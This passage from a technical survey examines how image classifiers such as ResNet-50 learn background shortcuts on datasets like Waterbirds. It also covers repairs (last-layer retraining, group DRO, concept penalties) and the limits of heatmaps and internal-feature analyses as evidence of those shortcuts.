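Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested what such a network does when there is no bird in the picture. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They then showed it photographs of land and water from Places, the collection that also supplied the Waterbirds backgrounds. On average, the network labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". The main text gives no match rate for these averages, and none of the three rates tested is the 95% usually used in Waterbirds.

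The network had to choose one of the two labels, so a wrong answer was inevitable. It answered "waterbird" for 93.9% of the water scenes but only 19.3% of the land scenes. A fixed preference for "waterbird" would have produced the same rate on both, so the difference of about 75 percentage points comes from the scene.

Ming and colleagues give the example of a network that confidently labels a boat on the water "waterbird". This is the reverse of labelling a snake a boat, and it is close to the imagined error of calling a swimming snake a duck. The network would probably also label a small snake on a lake "waterbird".

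Ming and colleagues tried to catch such errors by rejecting pictures on which the network had low confidence, as measured by a score computed from the logits. They set the threshold to accept 95% of real Waterbirds pictures. The table shows how many pictures without a bird also passed.

| Background matches the bird | Land and water scenes accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 15.3% |
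| 70% | 74.2% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 43.9% |

The results for the scenes varied by 12 to 13 points between training runs, so the rise from 60% to 74% is uncertain. More than half of the scenes passed even when the background was uncorrelated with the label, possibly because the scenes resemble the training pictures, whose backgrounds come from the same collection. A different check, which measures how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures, almost always rejected unrelated images but still accepted 69% of the scenes at the 70% match rate.

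Ming and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that a network can be confident without any evidence from the object. For a picture with no bird, the model's probability has the form

P("waterbird") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × s + c)))

where s is the strength of the watery features, w is their weight and c depends on how common waterbirds are in training. If w isn't zero, a strong enough scene can produce any confidence below 100%. With c = 0 and w × s = 3, for example, the model gives "waterbird" 95%.

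### Why training favours the scene

A simplified version of Waterbirds shows how learning the background can hinder learning the bird. In this version, both kinds of bird are equally common, the background matches the label 95% of the time, and the bird always matches it. Training changes the weights in proportion to an error signal, which is 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. An untrained network assigns each label a probability of 50%, so the error signal for every picture starts at 0.5.

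Now suppose that the network learns the background first. The best it can do with the background alone is to give 95% to the label that matches the scene. The signal falls to 0.05 for the 95% of pictures where this label is correct, and rises to 0.95 for the other 5%. The average is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

or about a fifth of the starting value. The network can still learn the bird, but the push to do so is only a fifth as strong. Half of this remaining push comes from the mismatched pictures, which in the real dataset are just 240 of the 4,795.

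If the background matches a fraction r of the time, the remaining signal is 2 × r × (1 − r).

| Background matches | Signal left for learning the bird | Share of the starting signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 70% | 0.42 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.18 | 36% |
| 95% | 0.095 | 19% |
| 99% | 0.020 | 4% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

This calculation assumes that the network learns the background first but doesn't explain why. At the start, the bird gets the stronger push. It matches the label in every picture, so its push is 0.5. The background matches the label in 95% of pictures and conflicts with it in 5%, so its push is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45.

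The background therefore needs some other advantage, such as stronger features. In a simple linear model, a feature's contribution to the logit grows in proportion to the push times the square of the feature's size. If the background feature is twice as large as the bird feature, its contribution initially grows at a rate of 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, compared with 0.5 for the bird. The background may produce stronger and more consistent features because a forest or an ocean fills most of the picture and looks much the same from one picture to the next, while waterbirds range from albatrosses to puffins, but this is a guess.

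Sagawa and colleagues' results fit this order of learning. After one pass through the training set, a network averaged 93.8% accuracy but got only 6.7% right in its worst group. After 300 passes, it averaged 97.3% and got 60.0% right in its worst group. The surplus of landbirds can't explain the early result by itself, because a network that always answered "landbird" would average only 77%. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, the network must have recognised more than three-quarters of the waterbirds on water to average 93.8%, while missing almost all of those on land.

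After 300 passes, the network labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it still got 40% of the new pictures in its worst group wrong. It had probably memorised many of the exceptions using details specific to each picture, such as an unusual branch. Memorising them also removes the signal they provide. In the simplified example, that would again halve the remaining push towards learning the bird.

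### The preference for simple cues

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest cue that solves a task. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrates it on artificial data, where a cue's simplicity can be defined exactly, by the number of pieces that a classifier made of straight segments needs to separate the classes with that cue alone. A single cut-off is enough for the simplest cue, while the values of a harder cue fall into five bands that alternate between the two classes.

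Researchers trained several types of network on data containing one simple cue and several harder ones, then scrambled either the simple cue or all the harder ones. The networks did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5) when the simple cue was scrambled, even though the harder cues were intact, but they still separated the classes perfectly (an AUC of 1) when all the harder cues were scrambled. Adding more of the harder cues to the data made no difference.

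*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines simplicity bias and proves it for networks with one hidden layer between input and output. These are much smaller than the networks in use, such as ResNet-50, which has about 50 layers. The paper also notes that earlier work used partly artificial images because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. The theory makes the bias more credible, but it can't establish that a lake is a simpler cue than a duck for a particular network.

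Kirichenko and colleagues tested how strong the bias towards a simple cue is when that cue is slightly unreliable. Their Dominoes pictures have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. The bottom half shows one of two things that are harder to tell apart: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always determines the label, while the top half matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training pictures.

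When the top half always matched, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% right in the worst group. When it matched 99% or 95% of the time, they learned the bottom half well. Even the 4% of the starting signal that remains at a 99% match rate was evidently enough in this setting. The calculation above describes how fast the networks learn, and a slow start matters less if training goes on long enough.

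Some of the networks that scored 0% still contained information about the bottom half. Kirichenko and colleagues took the features from the end of each network and trained a simple new classifier on them, using balanced pictures. The new classifier did well on the digits and the clothing, even when the top half had matched the bottom half perfectly during the network's training. But for cars and trucks, where the gap in difficulty between the halves was largest, a perfectly reliable shortcut kept the network from learning the object properly.

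### Whether the network learned the bird

A network that fails on waterbirds in a forest might never have learned what a waterbird looks like, or it might recognise the bird but give the forest more weight. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these possibilities by testing networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. They used their own versions of Waterbirds, which varied in how often the background matched the type of bird.

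| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

All four networks did almost equally well when the birds were shown on a grey background. One network had trained only on pictures whose background matched the bird, so it had no examples from which to learn to rely on the bird rather than the background. It misclassified most pictures in the group where it did worst, but still recognised about 94% of the birds on grey.

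These results are compatible if the bird and the background contribute separately to the logit, as in the toy example of the snake. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this is roughly true for Waterbirds, where the logits for a whole picture are close to the sum of the logits for its bird and its background.

However, Kirichenko and colleagues, like Sagawa and colleagues, started from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Training on Waterbirds may have needed only to connect existing bird features to the new labels. The networks in the Dominoes experiments started without such training, yet they too learned the harder cue in most cases.

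Low worst-group accuracy is weak evidence of a shortcut unless the network classifies the same bird much more accurately on its usual background. The network in the last row of the table was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the dataset's link between scenes and labels. Yet it did about as badly on images with backgrounds as the network trained on the 95% version. A busy scene can lower accuracy because it is unfamiliar to the network, or because of associations the network learned from ImageNet.

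### Retraining only the last layer

If a network recognises the bird but relies too much on the background, changing the weights in its last layer should correct many of the errors. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting. They train a network on the misleading pictures as usual, then replace its last layer with a new one trained on a small set in which all four groups are equally large. The rest of the network stays unchanged. A penalty on large weights helps keep the new layer from using unnecessary features.

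Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the training groups, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the network lost a cue that usually helped. The network must already have learned the features needed to recognise most of the birds, because the second step could only give them different weights.

The balanced set also contains equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, which removes the earlier reason to favour "landbird". That alone would help with waterbirds on land but should hurt with landbirds on water. In Le and colleagues' repetition, however, accuracy for landbirds on water also rose, from 86.5% to 91.3%. The gap between the two backgrounds shrank from 13.1 to 4.2 points for landbirds, and from 23.7 to 2.5 for waterbirds. The new layer must therefore have reduced the influence of the background as well.

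Retraining the last layer is less effective against other shortcuts, such as reliance on texture, than it was for birds on backgrounds. Researchers measure reliance on texture with pictures like the cat with an elephant's skin, counting how often a network classifies them by shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 did so in 21.4% of cases. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on pictures with altered textures, the figure rose to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%. An ordinary network may never learn some of the shape features used by the network trained entirely on altered textures.

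Le and colleagues challenge the claim that retraining the last layer removes the shortcut. Most of their evidence comes from photographs of skin growths, which a network must label benign or malignant. In the training data, 46% of the benign growths have a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy for malignant growths without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%.

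The researchers then examined individual features. Some responded only to patches, and the new layer ignored the ones they identified. Others responded only to the growth. A third kind responded to the growth when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one, and the new layer kept some of these. Changing the weight of such a feature cannot make it detect growths reliably.

It is unclear how much these mixed features matter. Le and colleagues identified them with heatmaps, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate. They also warn against generalising from the skin images to other datasets. In simpler cases, a mixed feature can be harmless. If one feature is the sum of a bird signal and a water signal, and another measures water alone, the last layer can subtract the second from the first to leave only the bird signal.

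The accuracy figures from the skin images suggest a further problem, which Le and colleagues don't discuss.

| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

After retraining, the network did better on pictures with a patch than on those without one, by 18 points for benign growths and 13 for malignant ones. Patches shouldn't help if the network had learned to ignore them, and they should make malignant growths harder to recognise if it still treated them as a sign of a benign growth.

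The network may have learned a new shortcut, telling pasted patches from real ones. No real malignant picture had a patch, so the researchers pasted patches onto some of them. In the retraining pictures, every pasted patch therefore appeared with a malignant growth and every real patch with a benign one. The same shortcut would have worked in the test pictures. Pasting patches onto benign growths as well would test this explanation.

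### Training on the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues developed a repair that works on the whole network. Instead of minimising the average error over all pictures, their method, group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over the weights: max(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

Here E₁ to E₄ are the average errors of the four groups. In practice, the method keeps a weight for each group. After each step, it raises the weights of groups with large errors, so their pictures have more influence on the next step.

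Group DRO isn't a reliable solution by itself. A large network can memorise every training picture, which brings the training error for all four groups close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve. For this reason, group DRO did no better than ordinary training on a second dataset, of celebrity faces. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 76.9%.

Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation, either by penalising large weights strongly or by stopping training early. Under the strong penalty, ordinary training got 21.3% right in the worst group, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. The network could no longer fit every picture, and ordinary training did badly on the smallest group because that group hardly affects the average. With both methods tuned, ordinary training got 63.7% right in the worst group and group DRO got 91.4%.

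A simpler method, sampling all four groups equally often, came close at 88.0%. The background then matches the label only half the time, so the bird keeps its full error signal in the calculation above. But each of the 56 waterbirds on land appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land, which makes those pictures easy to memorise. Group DRO can adjust for this by adding a larger allowance to the errors of small groups. Under the strong penalty, this raised its worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

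The improvement supports Kirichenko and colleagues' view that the features were not the main problem. Group DRO can change every layer, yet on Waterbirds it did no better than retraining only the last layer, which reached 92.9%. However, Group DRO requires background labels for every training picture, while last-layer retraining requires them only for a small balanced set, though it also uses that set to adjust the network's weights.

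The method still helps when the groups are only roughly right. In the celebrity dataset, hair colour was the label and gender was the misleading cue. When the researchers defined the groups using lipstick instead of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, accuracy in the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Someone still has to suspect a cue related to the true one before training starts.

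### When a repair strengthens another shortcut

Most of these methods remove only the cues that researchers have named. If a dataset contains several shortcuts, removing one can make the network rely more on another. Suppose reeds also appear in the Waterbirds pictures and match the label 90% of the time, independently of the water. While the network can use the water, the average error signal falls to 0.095, and the push towards using the reeds is 0.095 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.076. If researchers balance the water across the two kinds of bird but overlook the reeds, the error signal stays at 0.5 until the network learns another cue. The push towards using the reeds is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, about five times as strong.

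The repair also gives the bird more weight, so it may still help overall. But a test set balanced only for water would not reveal the new dependence on reeds. Likewise, the test set of skin images had the same pasted patches as the retraining images.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares repair methods under harder conditions than the original studies, with little data, very strong shortcuts, and the same imbalance in the validation pictures as in the training pictures. Researchers use validation pictures to choose a method's settings. Sagawa and colleagues balanced theirs, and acknowledge that tuning would otherwise be harder and noisier. If a validation set of 1,000 pictures had the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set, it would contain only about 12 waterbirds on land. If a method's true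 accuracy on such birds were 75%, its measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, too large to distinguish most of the repairs described here.

Delzer and Bender compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in which a network's features change when the misleading cue is present. It then replaces each picture's value along that direction with the average for pictures without the cue. This can also remove useful information if the features of the object overlap with those of the cue.
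- RR-ClArC uses the same kind of direction but trains the network to be less sensitive to it.
- CFKD creates altered versions of training pictures that change the network's answer, and adds them to the training set to break the link between cue and label.

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

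CFKD was the only one of the five methods that didn't require knowing which pictures contain the misleading cue. But it needs image edits that change the right things, and correct labels for the edited pictures. For the other methods, Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heatmaps of the network's decisions. This worked poorly when the features were complex or one group was very small. Very small groups are common where shortcuts are strong, so clustering works poorly in some of the cases where people most need it.

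### When the bird and the background always match

If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land, there is no minority group to emphasise during training. The labels are equally consistent with a rule about birds and a rule about backgrounds. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, built such a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images. With DINOv2, a vision transformer that had already learned general image features, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%.

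To tell the network which cue to avoid, the researchers used 64 additional birds, each shown once on water and once on land. They didn't need to know which were waterbirds. For each bird, they subtracted the network's features for the land picture from those for the water picture, then averaged the differences. The bird is the same in both pictures, so the result mostly reflects the background. They then trained the network to minimise

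total error = labelling error + λ × average of²

where the background effect measures how much the output depends on the features along this direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Different ways of measuring the effect gave worst-group accuracies between 93% and 97.7%, close to the result of training on balanced data.

The penalty worked less well when the researchers calculated the direction only once. As training continued, the network began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recalculating the direction every 50 steps kept up with these changes and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

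These results come from Goodfire, the company that developed the method, and the test used only 256 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The experiment still shows that a little extra information may be enough when the training labels can't separate object from scene. To apply the method to the swimming snake, researchers would first have to suspect that the model relies on the water. They would then need pairs of pictures, with or without labels, showing the same animal or boat on a lake and on gravel.

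## What heatmaps and internal features show

Most of the repairs in the previous section work only if researchers already suspect a particular cue, such as water. To find such cues, they can trace a label's score back to the pixels or examine the features inside the network. Both approaches have uncovered real shortcuts, but a heatmap that highlights water is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks.

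### How a heatmap divides a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit for one label and works backwards through the network. It divides the logit among the features in the last layer, then divides each feature's share among the values that produced it, and so on until it reaches the pixels. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* gives the basic rule:

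Rᵢ = sum over all j of: Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (z₁ⱼ + z₂ⱼ + … + zₙⱼ)

Here Rⱼ is the share that unit j has received, and zᵢⱼ is how much unit i contributed to unit j, usually i's value multiplied by the weight between them. Each step only divides up what it receives, so the pixels' shares, called relevance, add up to the logit.

The toy snake on the lake had a "boat" logit of 2.6. Suppose, as an invented breakdown, that 2.4 of this came from a feature for ripples and 0.2 from a feature for long outlines, and that several parts of the picture contributed to each feature.

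| Part of the picture | Through the ripple feature | Through the outline feature | Relevance for "boat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 1.60 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| Wake | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Snake | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Total | 2.40 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

The surroundings, including the wake, account for 87% of the score. But if the snake fills 5 of 49 cells, as before, its cells average 0.07 and the others 0.05. The heatmap would be slightly brighter on the snake, so a viewer could easily conclude that the water mattered less than the snake.

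A heatmap for "boat" also explains only the "boat" logit, while the label depends on the differences between logits. If the lake raised the "boat" and "duck" logits equally, the lake would be bright on the "boat" heatmap without affecting the choice between the two labels. Tracing back the difference between the two logits avoids this problem.

Negative contributions allow more than one way to divide the score. Suppose water contributes +3 to a feature, scales contribute −1, and the feature has a relevance of 2. The basic rule gives the water 3 and the scales −1. A common alternative treats positive and negative contributions separately and gives the water 4 and the scales −2. Both results add up to 2, so the total can't show which heatmap is right.

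### Boats, horses and a photographer's tag

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used LRP in *Analyzing Classifiers* to compare two classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 labels. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises the edges and textures in many small patches of a picture. The other was a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on Pascal photographs. The table shows their average precision, which is 100% if every picture containing the object ranks above every picture without it.

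| Label | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |

The two models score almost the same on horses, but their heatmaps differ greatly. In one horse picture, nearly all the older classifier's relevance was on a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner, while the network's was on the horse. Similar tags appear in about a fifth of Pascal's horse pictures, and apparently nobody had noticed them in years of using the collection as a benchmark.

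The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer and heatmap stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier labelled it "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence that the older classifier relied on the tag than the heatmap that led to them.

The older classifier's relevance was mostly on the water below the boat, while the network's was mostly on the boat itself. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* adds that boats and people in front of the water sometimes had negative relevance in the older classifier, probably because they hid the water. The shipwreck on land, which the older classifier labelled "aeroplane", fits this explanation. But a wreck on land differs from an ordinary boat picture in more than the missing water, so the evidence is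 less complete for boats than for horses.

Bach and colleagues also measured the use of context for each label:

ratio = average relevance per pixel outside the object's box / average relevance per pixel inside it

The ratio was generally higher for the older classifier, especially for "boat" and "aeroplane". This ratio can be misread. In the toy snake example, it is 0.05 / 0.07, or about 0.7, which looks like reliance on the object, although most of the score comes from the surroundings. The comparison between the classifiers is also slightly uneven, because the researchers had to spread the older one's relevance evenly over each patch, so some of the object's relevance would have spilled outside its box.

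The researchers offer several reasons why the network relied less on context. It had trained on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied than Pascal and has many overlapping labels, so it already had suitable features for animals and vehicles. The older classifier computed separate features for different areas of the picture, which made it easy to learn that water at the bottom means "boat". Because the older classifier had not trained on ImageNet, the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the type of classifier.

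The network had its own shortcut, which was to use plain blue strips at the edges of a picture as a cue for "aeroplane". It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the gaps by repeating the pixels along the border, and in aeroplane pictures this usually produced such strips. Changing how they filled the gaps strongly affected the network's output.

They had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 labels by hand, but found it by shrinking the heatmaps to a coarse grid and having a program group similar ones. For the older classifier's horse pictures, the same method separated heatmaps centred on the horse and rider from those centred on tags or on the hurdles at riding competitions. Grouping heatmaps can therefore reveal a cue that nobody was looking for, as long as it appears in a similar place in many pictures.

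### Asking people what a feature responds to

A heatmap for a label combines many features. For Salient ImageNet, Singla and Feizi examined features one at a time. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to pixels, because people find such networks' features easier to interpret. For each of 232 ImageNet labels, they selected the five features that contributed most to the label's logit on average.

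Five annotators judged each feature. They saw the five pictures in which it was strongest, heatmaps for the feature, and versions of the pictures that a program had altered to make the feature even stronger. Each annotator decided whether the feature focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi counted the feature as spurious. They counted 160 of the 1,160 features as spurious, and 93 of the labels had at least one spurious feature.

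The American coot is a dark waterbird that looks rather like a duck. Salient ImageNet records these answers for one of the coot's features, with confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Confidence | Reason, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 3 | The highlighted region is on the background |
| Background | 4 | It is mainly on the background but slightly overlaps the bird |
| Main object | 4 | It is on the coot's body |
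| Main object | 3 | It is on the bird's body |
| Background | 4 | It is on the water |

The vote was three to two, so the feature counts as spurious, but one changed answer would have made it core. The annotators' confidence doesn't settle the question, because it was almost the same on both sides. With five votes, the share of all possible annotators who would choose the background could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even if the true share were 40%, a panel of five would have a majority for the background about one time in three.

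More annotators would narrow that range, but they might still disagree for good reason. The feature could respond to the edge where the dark body meets the water, or to the bird in some pictures and the water in others. A majority vote would put such a mixed feature entirely in one category, so the split between annotators is more informative than the majority label.

Even a unanimous vote would show only that people agree on which part of the picture the heatmap highlights, not that the feature depends on water or that water affects the label. A simple check is to measure the feature on photographs of coots on grass and of ponds without coots. A water feature should be weak in the first group and strong in the second, and a coot feature should show the reverse pattern.

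Singla and Feizi tested the influence of whole image regions by adding noise to them, as in the drake example. This method alters the picture, and it also works on networks other than the one that supplied the features. It shows whether a region affects the label, but not which feature inside the network is responsible.

### Ranking pictures by their spurious cues

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended this approach to all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Annotators judged 630 of the 5,000 combinations of label and feature to be spurious, and these affected 357 labels. The researchers then used the spurious features to score each picture:

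spuriosity = average over the label's spurious features of (feature value − mean for the label) / standard deviation for the label

Suppose "otter" has two spurious features, one for water and one for reeds. In one photograph, using invented numbers, the water feature is 2 standard deviations above its average for otters and the reed feature is 0.5 below, so the photograph's score is the average of the two, (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. In the real ranking, otters in water come near the top and otters on land near the bottom.

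Moayeri and colleagues used the ranking to test models on unedited pictures. For each label, they compared accuracy on the ten validation pictures with the highest spurious-cue scores and the ten with the lowest. All 89 models did worse, on average, when the spurious cues were weak. The gap was largest for CLIP models and smallest for networks trained to resist tiny changes to pixels. This conflicts with the earlier noise experiments, in which convolutional networks trained that way depended more on the background than ordinary ones did. Adding noise is a different test from comparing naturally varying pictures, but the conflict remains unexplained.

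Different models also had large gaps for the same labels. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the training data influences these gaps far more than the training method does. That is plausible, but all the models were tested on the same ten pictures at each end of the ranking. As with CounterAnimal, other differences between the pictures may explain part of the agreement.

For some labels the gap was negative: models did worse when the spurious cues were strong. This can happen when a cue for one label is a stronger cue for another. A lake, for example, might suggest "water snake" but suggest "canoe" more strongly. But Moayeri and colleagues found that the high-scoring pictures for such labels often had the wrong official label or contained several objects. Labels with a negative gap are therefore a good place to look for mistakes caused by the scene, but someone still has to check whether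 each picture contains the object the model named, such as a canoe.

### Small sets of pixels that keep the label

In 2021, Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, measured how few pixels a network needs to keep its answer. Their program starts with the whole picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least. It looks for a small set S of remaining pixels for which

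P(original label, given only the pixels in S) ≥ threshold

For CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes, the researchers set the threshold at 99%. On average, fewer than 5% of a picture's 1,024 pixels, or about 50, were enough to reach it. The remaining pixels look meaningless to people, but when the researchers kept only 5% of the pixels in every test picture, the networks were as accurate as on full pictures and slightly more confident.

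For ImageNet's larger pictures, Carter and colleagues used a faster version of their method that masks many pixels at a time. The pixels that were enough for 90% confidence often lay along the picture's borders, away from where the labelled object usually is. A network can therefore be confident in a label when little or none of the object is visible.

The network may still use the object when it is visible. In a photograph of a boat, one set of pixels on the hull and another on the water could each be enough to produce the label. The program might return only the water pixels, even though they aren't necessary. Replacing the water in the full photograph would leave the label unchanged because the hull is also enough.

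The sets are also specific to one network. A ResNet-18 classified its own 5% sets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained on the same pictures from a different random start, had only 25.8% accuracy on them. Two other types of network scored 29.2% and 27.5%. Guessing would give 10%. A pattern that works for only one of two nearly identical networks is poor evidence of a general association, such as one between water and boats.

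Carter and colleagues argue that the patterns are still real regularities in the data, because new networks trained only on these sets of pixels reached nearly normal accuracy on the corresponding sets from test pictures. Random sets of the same size gave much lower accuracy. However, the first network's prediction determined which pixels were kept, so their positions could reveal that prediction. If the program tended to keep pixels at the top for "ship" and at the bottom for "frog", a new network could learn the labels from the positions alone. Masking the same positions in every picture would remove this clue.

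### Heatmaps and conspicuous details

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, re-examined the idea from the horse example that a heatmap highlights a tag because the network has learned to use it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it carried no information about the label. The third had no watermarks.

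The networks trained on the uneven version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same uneven pattern, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both test sets.

If heatmaps highlight what a network has learned to use, the watermark should stand out much more for the first group of networks. Clark and colleagues tested five heatmap methods, including two versions of LRP with the settings from the horse study. With every method, the watermarked area had about twice the average relevance per pixel, regardless of which pictures the network had trained on. Without a watermark, the same area had about average relevance.

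| Comparison | Share of the variation in relevance it explains |
|---|---|
| Watermark present or absent in the test picture | 45% to 67% |
| Watermark informative or uninformative during training | 2% to 3% |

The networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the most relevance. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly highlight conspicuous parts of a picture.

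They also reversed the numbers that encode brightness, so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels low ones, and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks did equally well. Yet with three of the five methods, including one version of LRP, adding a watermark now lowered the relevance of that area instead of raising it. One of the three showed no clear change for networks trained without watermarks.

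Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the relevance, which may have hidden part of what the networks learned. In a network that has learned the shortcut, the watermark should count towards "dog", while in a balanced network it should favour neither animal on average. Ignoring the sign makes the two cases look more alike. The experiment is strong evidence that a bright watermark on a heatmap doesn't reveal a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether signed heatmaps would do better.

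The horse finding still stands despite this result, because removing and adding the tag changed the classifier's answers. But the result weakens the usual argument that the heatmap itself proved the shortcut. Bach and colleagues had tested their heatmaps by adding noise to regions in order of relevance, and the classifier's score fell faster than when the order was random. However, conspicuous regions probably contain more useful information than random ones, so an edge detector might have passed that test too.

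Conspicuousness explains the boat heatmaps less convincingly. A boat usually has stronger edges than the water below it, yet the older classifier's relevance was mostly on the water. Someone could apply Clark and colleagues' design here by training some networks on boats that appear mostly on water and others on boats that appear equally often on water and land, then comparing their heatmaps for the same photographs.

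### Information from other parts of the picture

Features have a similar problem, because a feature's position in the picture doesn't establish where its information came from. Karjauv found information about the object in background cells, and many patches in the ImageNet-OOC1k experiments carried the label of an object they didn't show. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports that features at one part of an animal can also carry information about its other parts.

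Researchers trained simple classifiers to predict details of a bird, such as wing colour, from a vision model's internal features at one part of the bird's body. With DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, features from the head predicted details of the wings almost as well as features from the wings did, and vice versa.

Correlations between body parts in real birds could explain some of this, since a species with a certain head usually has a certain kind of wing. Aniraj and colleagues therefore compared two procedures. In one, the network processed the whole picture and they then selected the features at the head. In the other, they isolated the head before the network computed the features, which kept out information from the wings. The second procedure made the features much more specific to the correct part, so natural correlations alone can't explain the first result.

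For the coot, a feature highlighted on the water might therefore contain information about the bird. Similarly, a feature on the snake's body might partly encode the lake. Aniraj and colleagues tested transformers, whereas Salient ImageNet used a convolutional network, so the amount of leakage may differ. Covering the bird and measuring the water feature again would directly test whether that feature depends on the bird.

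Researchers can also change the features themselves. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) treat a concept such as "harbour" as a direction in a network's features and erase it by removing the features' component in that direction. They search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a label when all the other listed concepts are erased, and for the smallest sets whose removal changes the label. Keeping "harbour" was enough to preserve the label "ship" for some pictures of ships, as was keeping "forest" to preserve "deer" for some pictures of deer.

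These results suggest a strong reliance on surroundings, but the "harbour" direction may partly encode ships. Canizales and colleagues derive it from CLIP's representation of captions about harbours, which usually accompany photographs of ships.

Erasing a concept can also leave clues to it behind. Suppose the directions for "water" and "harbour" have a similarity of 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and a picture's features point exactly towards "harbour". Removing the water direction reduces the features' similarity to "water" from 0.6 to 0, but their similarity to "harbour" only falls from 1 to 0.8. The rest of the network might still treat the scene as containing water, because harbours contain water. If the label "ship" survives, the network may not need water, or it may have relied on the remaining clues to water. If the label changes, the weaker similarity to "harbour"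 could be the reason.

### Claims that need a changed picture

A heatmap or internal feature can suggest which part of a photograph to change. In the shark study, Levin and colleagues used highlighted pixels this way before covering parts of the picture. Showing what caused a label requires changing the picture as well, and which pictures to use depends on the claim being tested.

| Claim | Evidence from heatmaps or features | Further test |
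|---|---|---|
| A feature responds to water | It is strongest in pictures of water, and annotators agree on the highlighted region | Measure it on empty lakes and on boats ashore |
| Water raises the "boat" score in this photograph | The water has positive relevance for "boat" | Replace only the water and measure the logit |
| Water caused this snake's label | The water has positive relevance for "boat" minus "snake" | Replace only the water and see whether "boat" loses first place |
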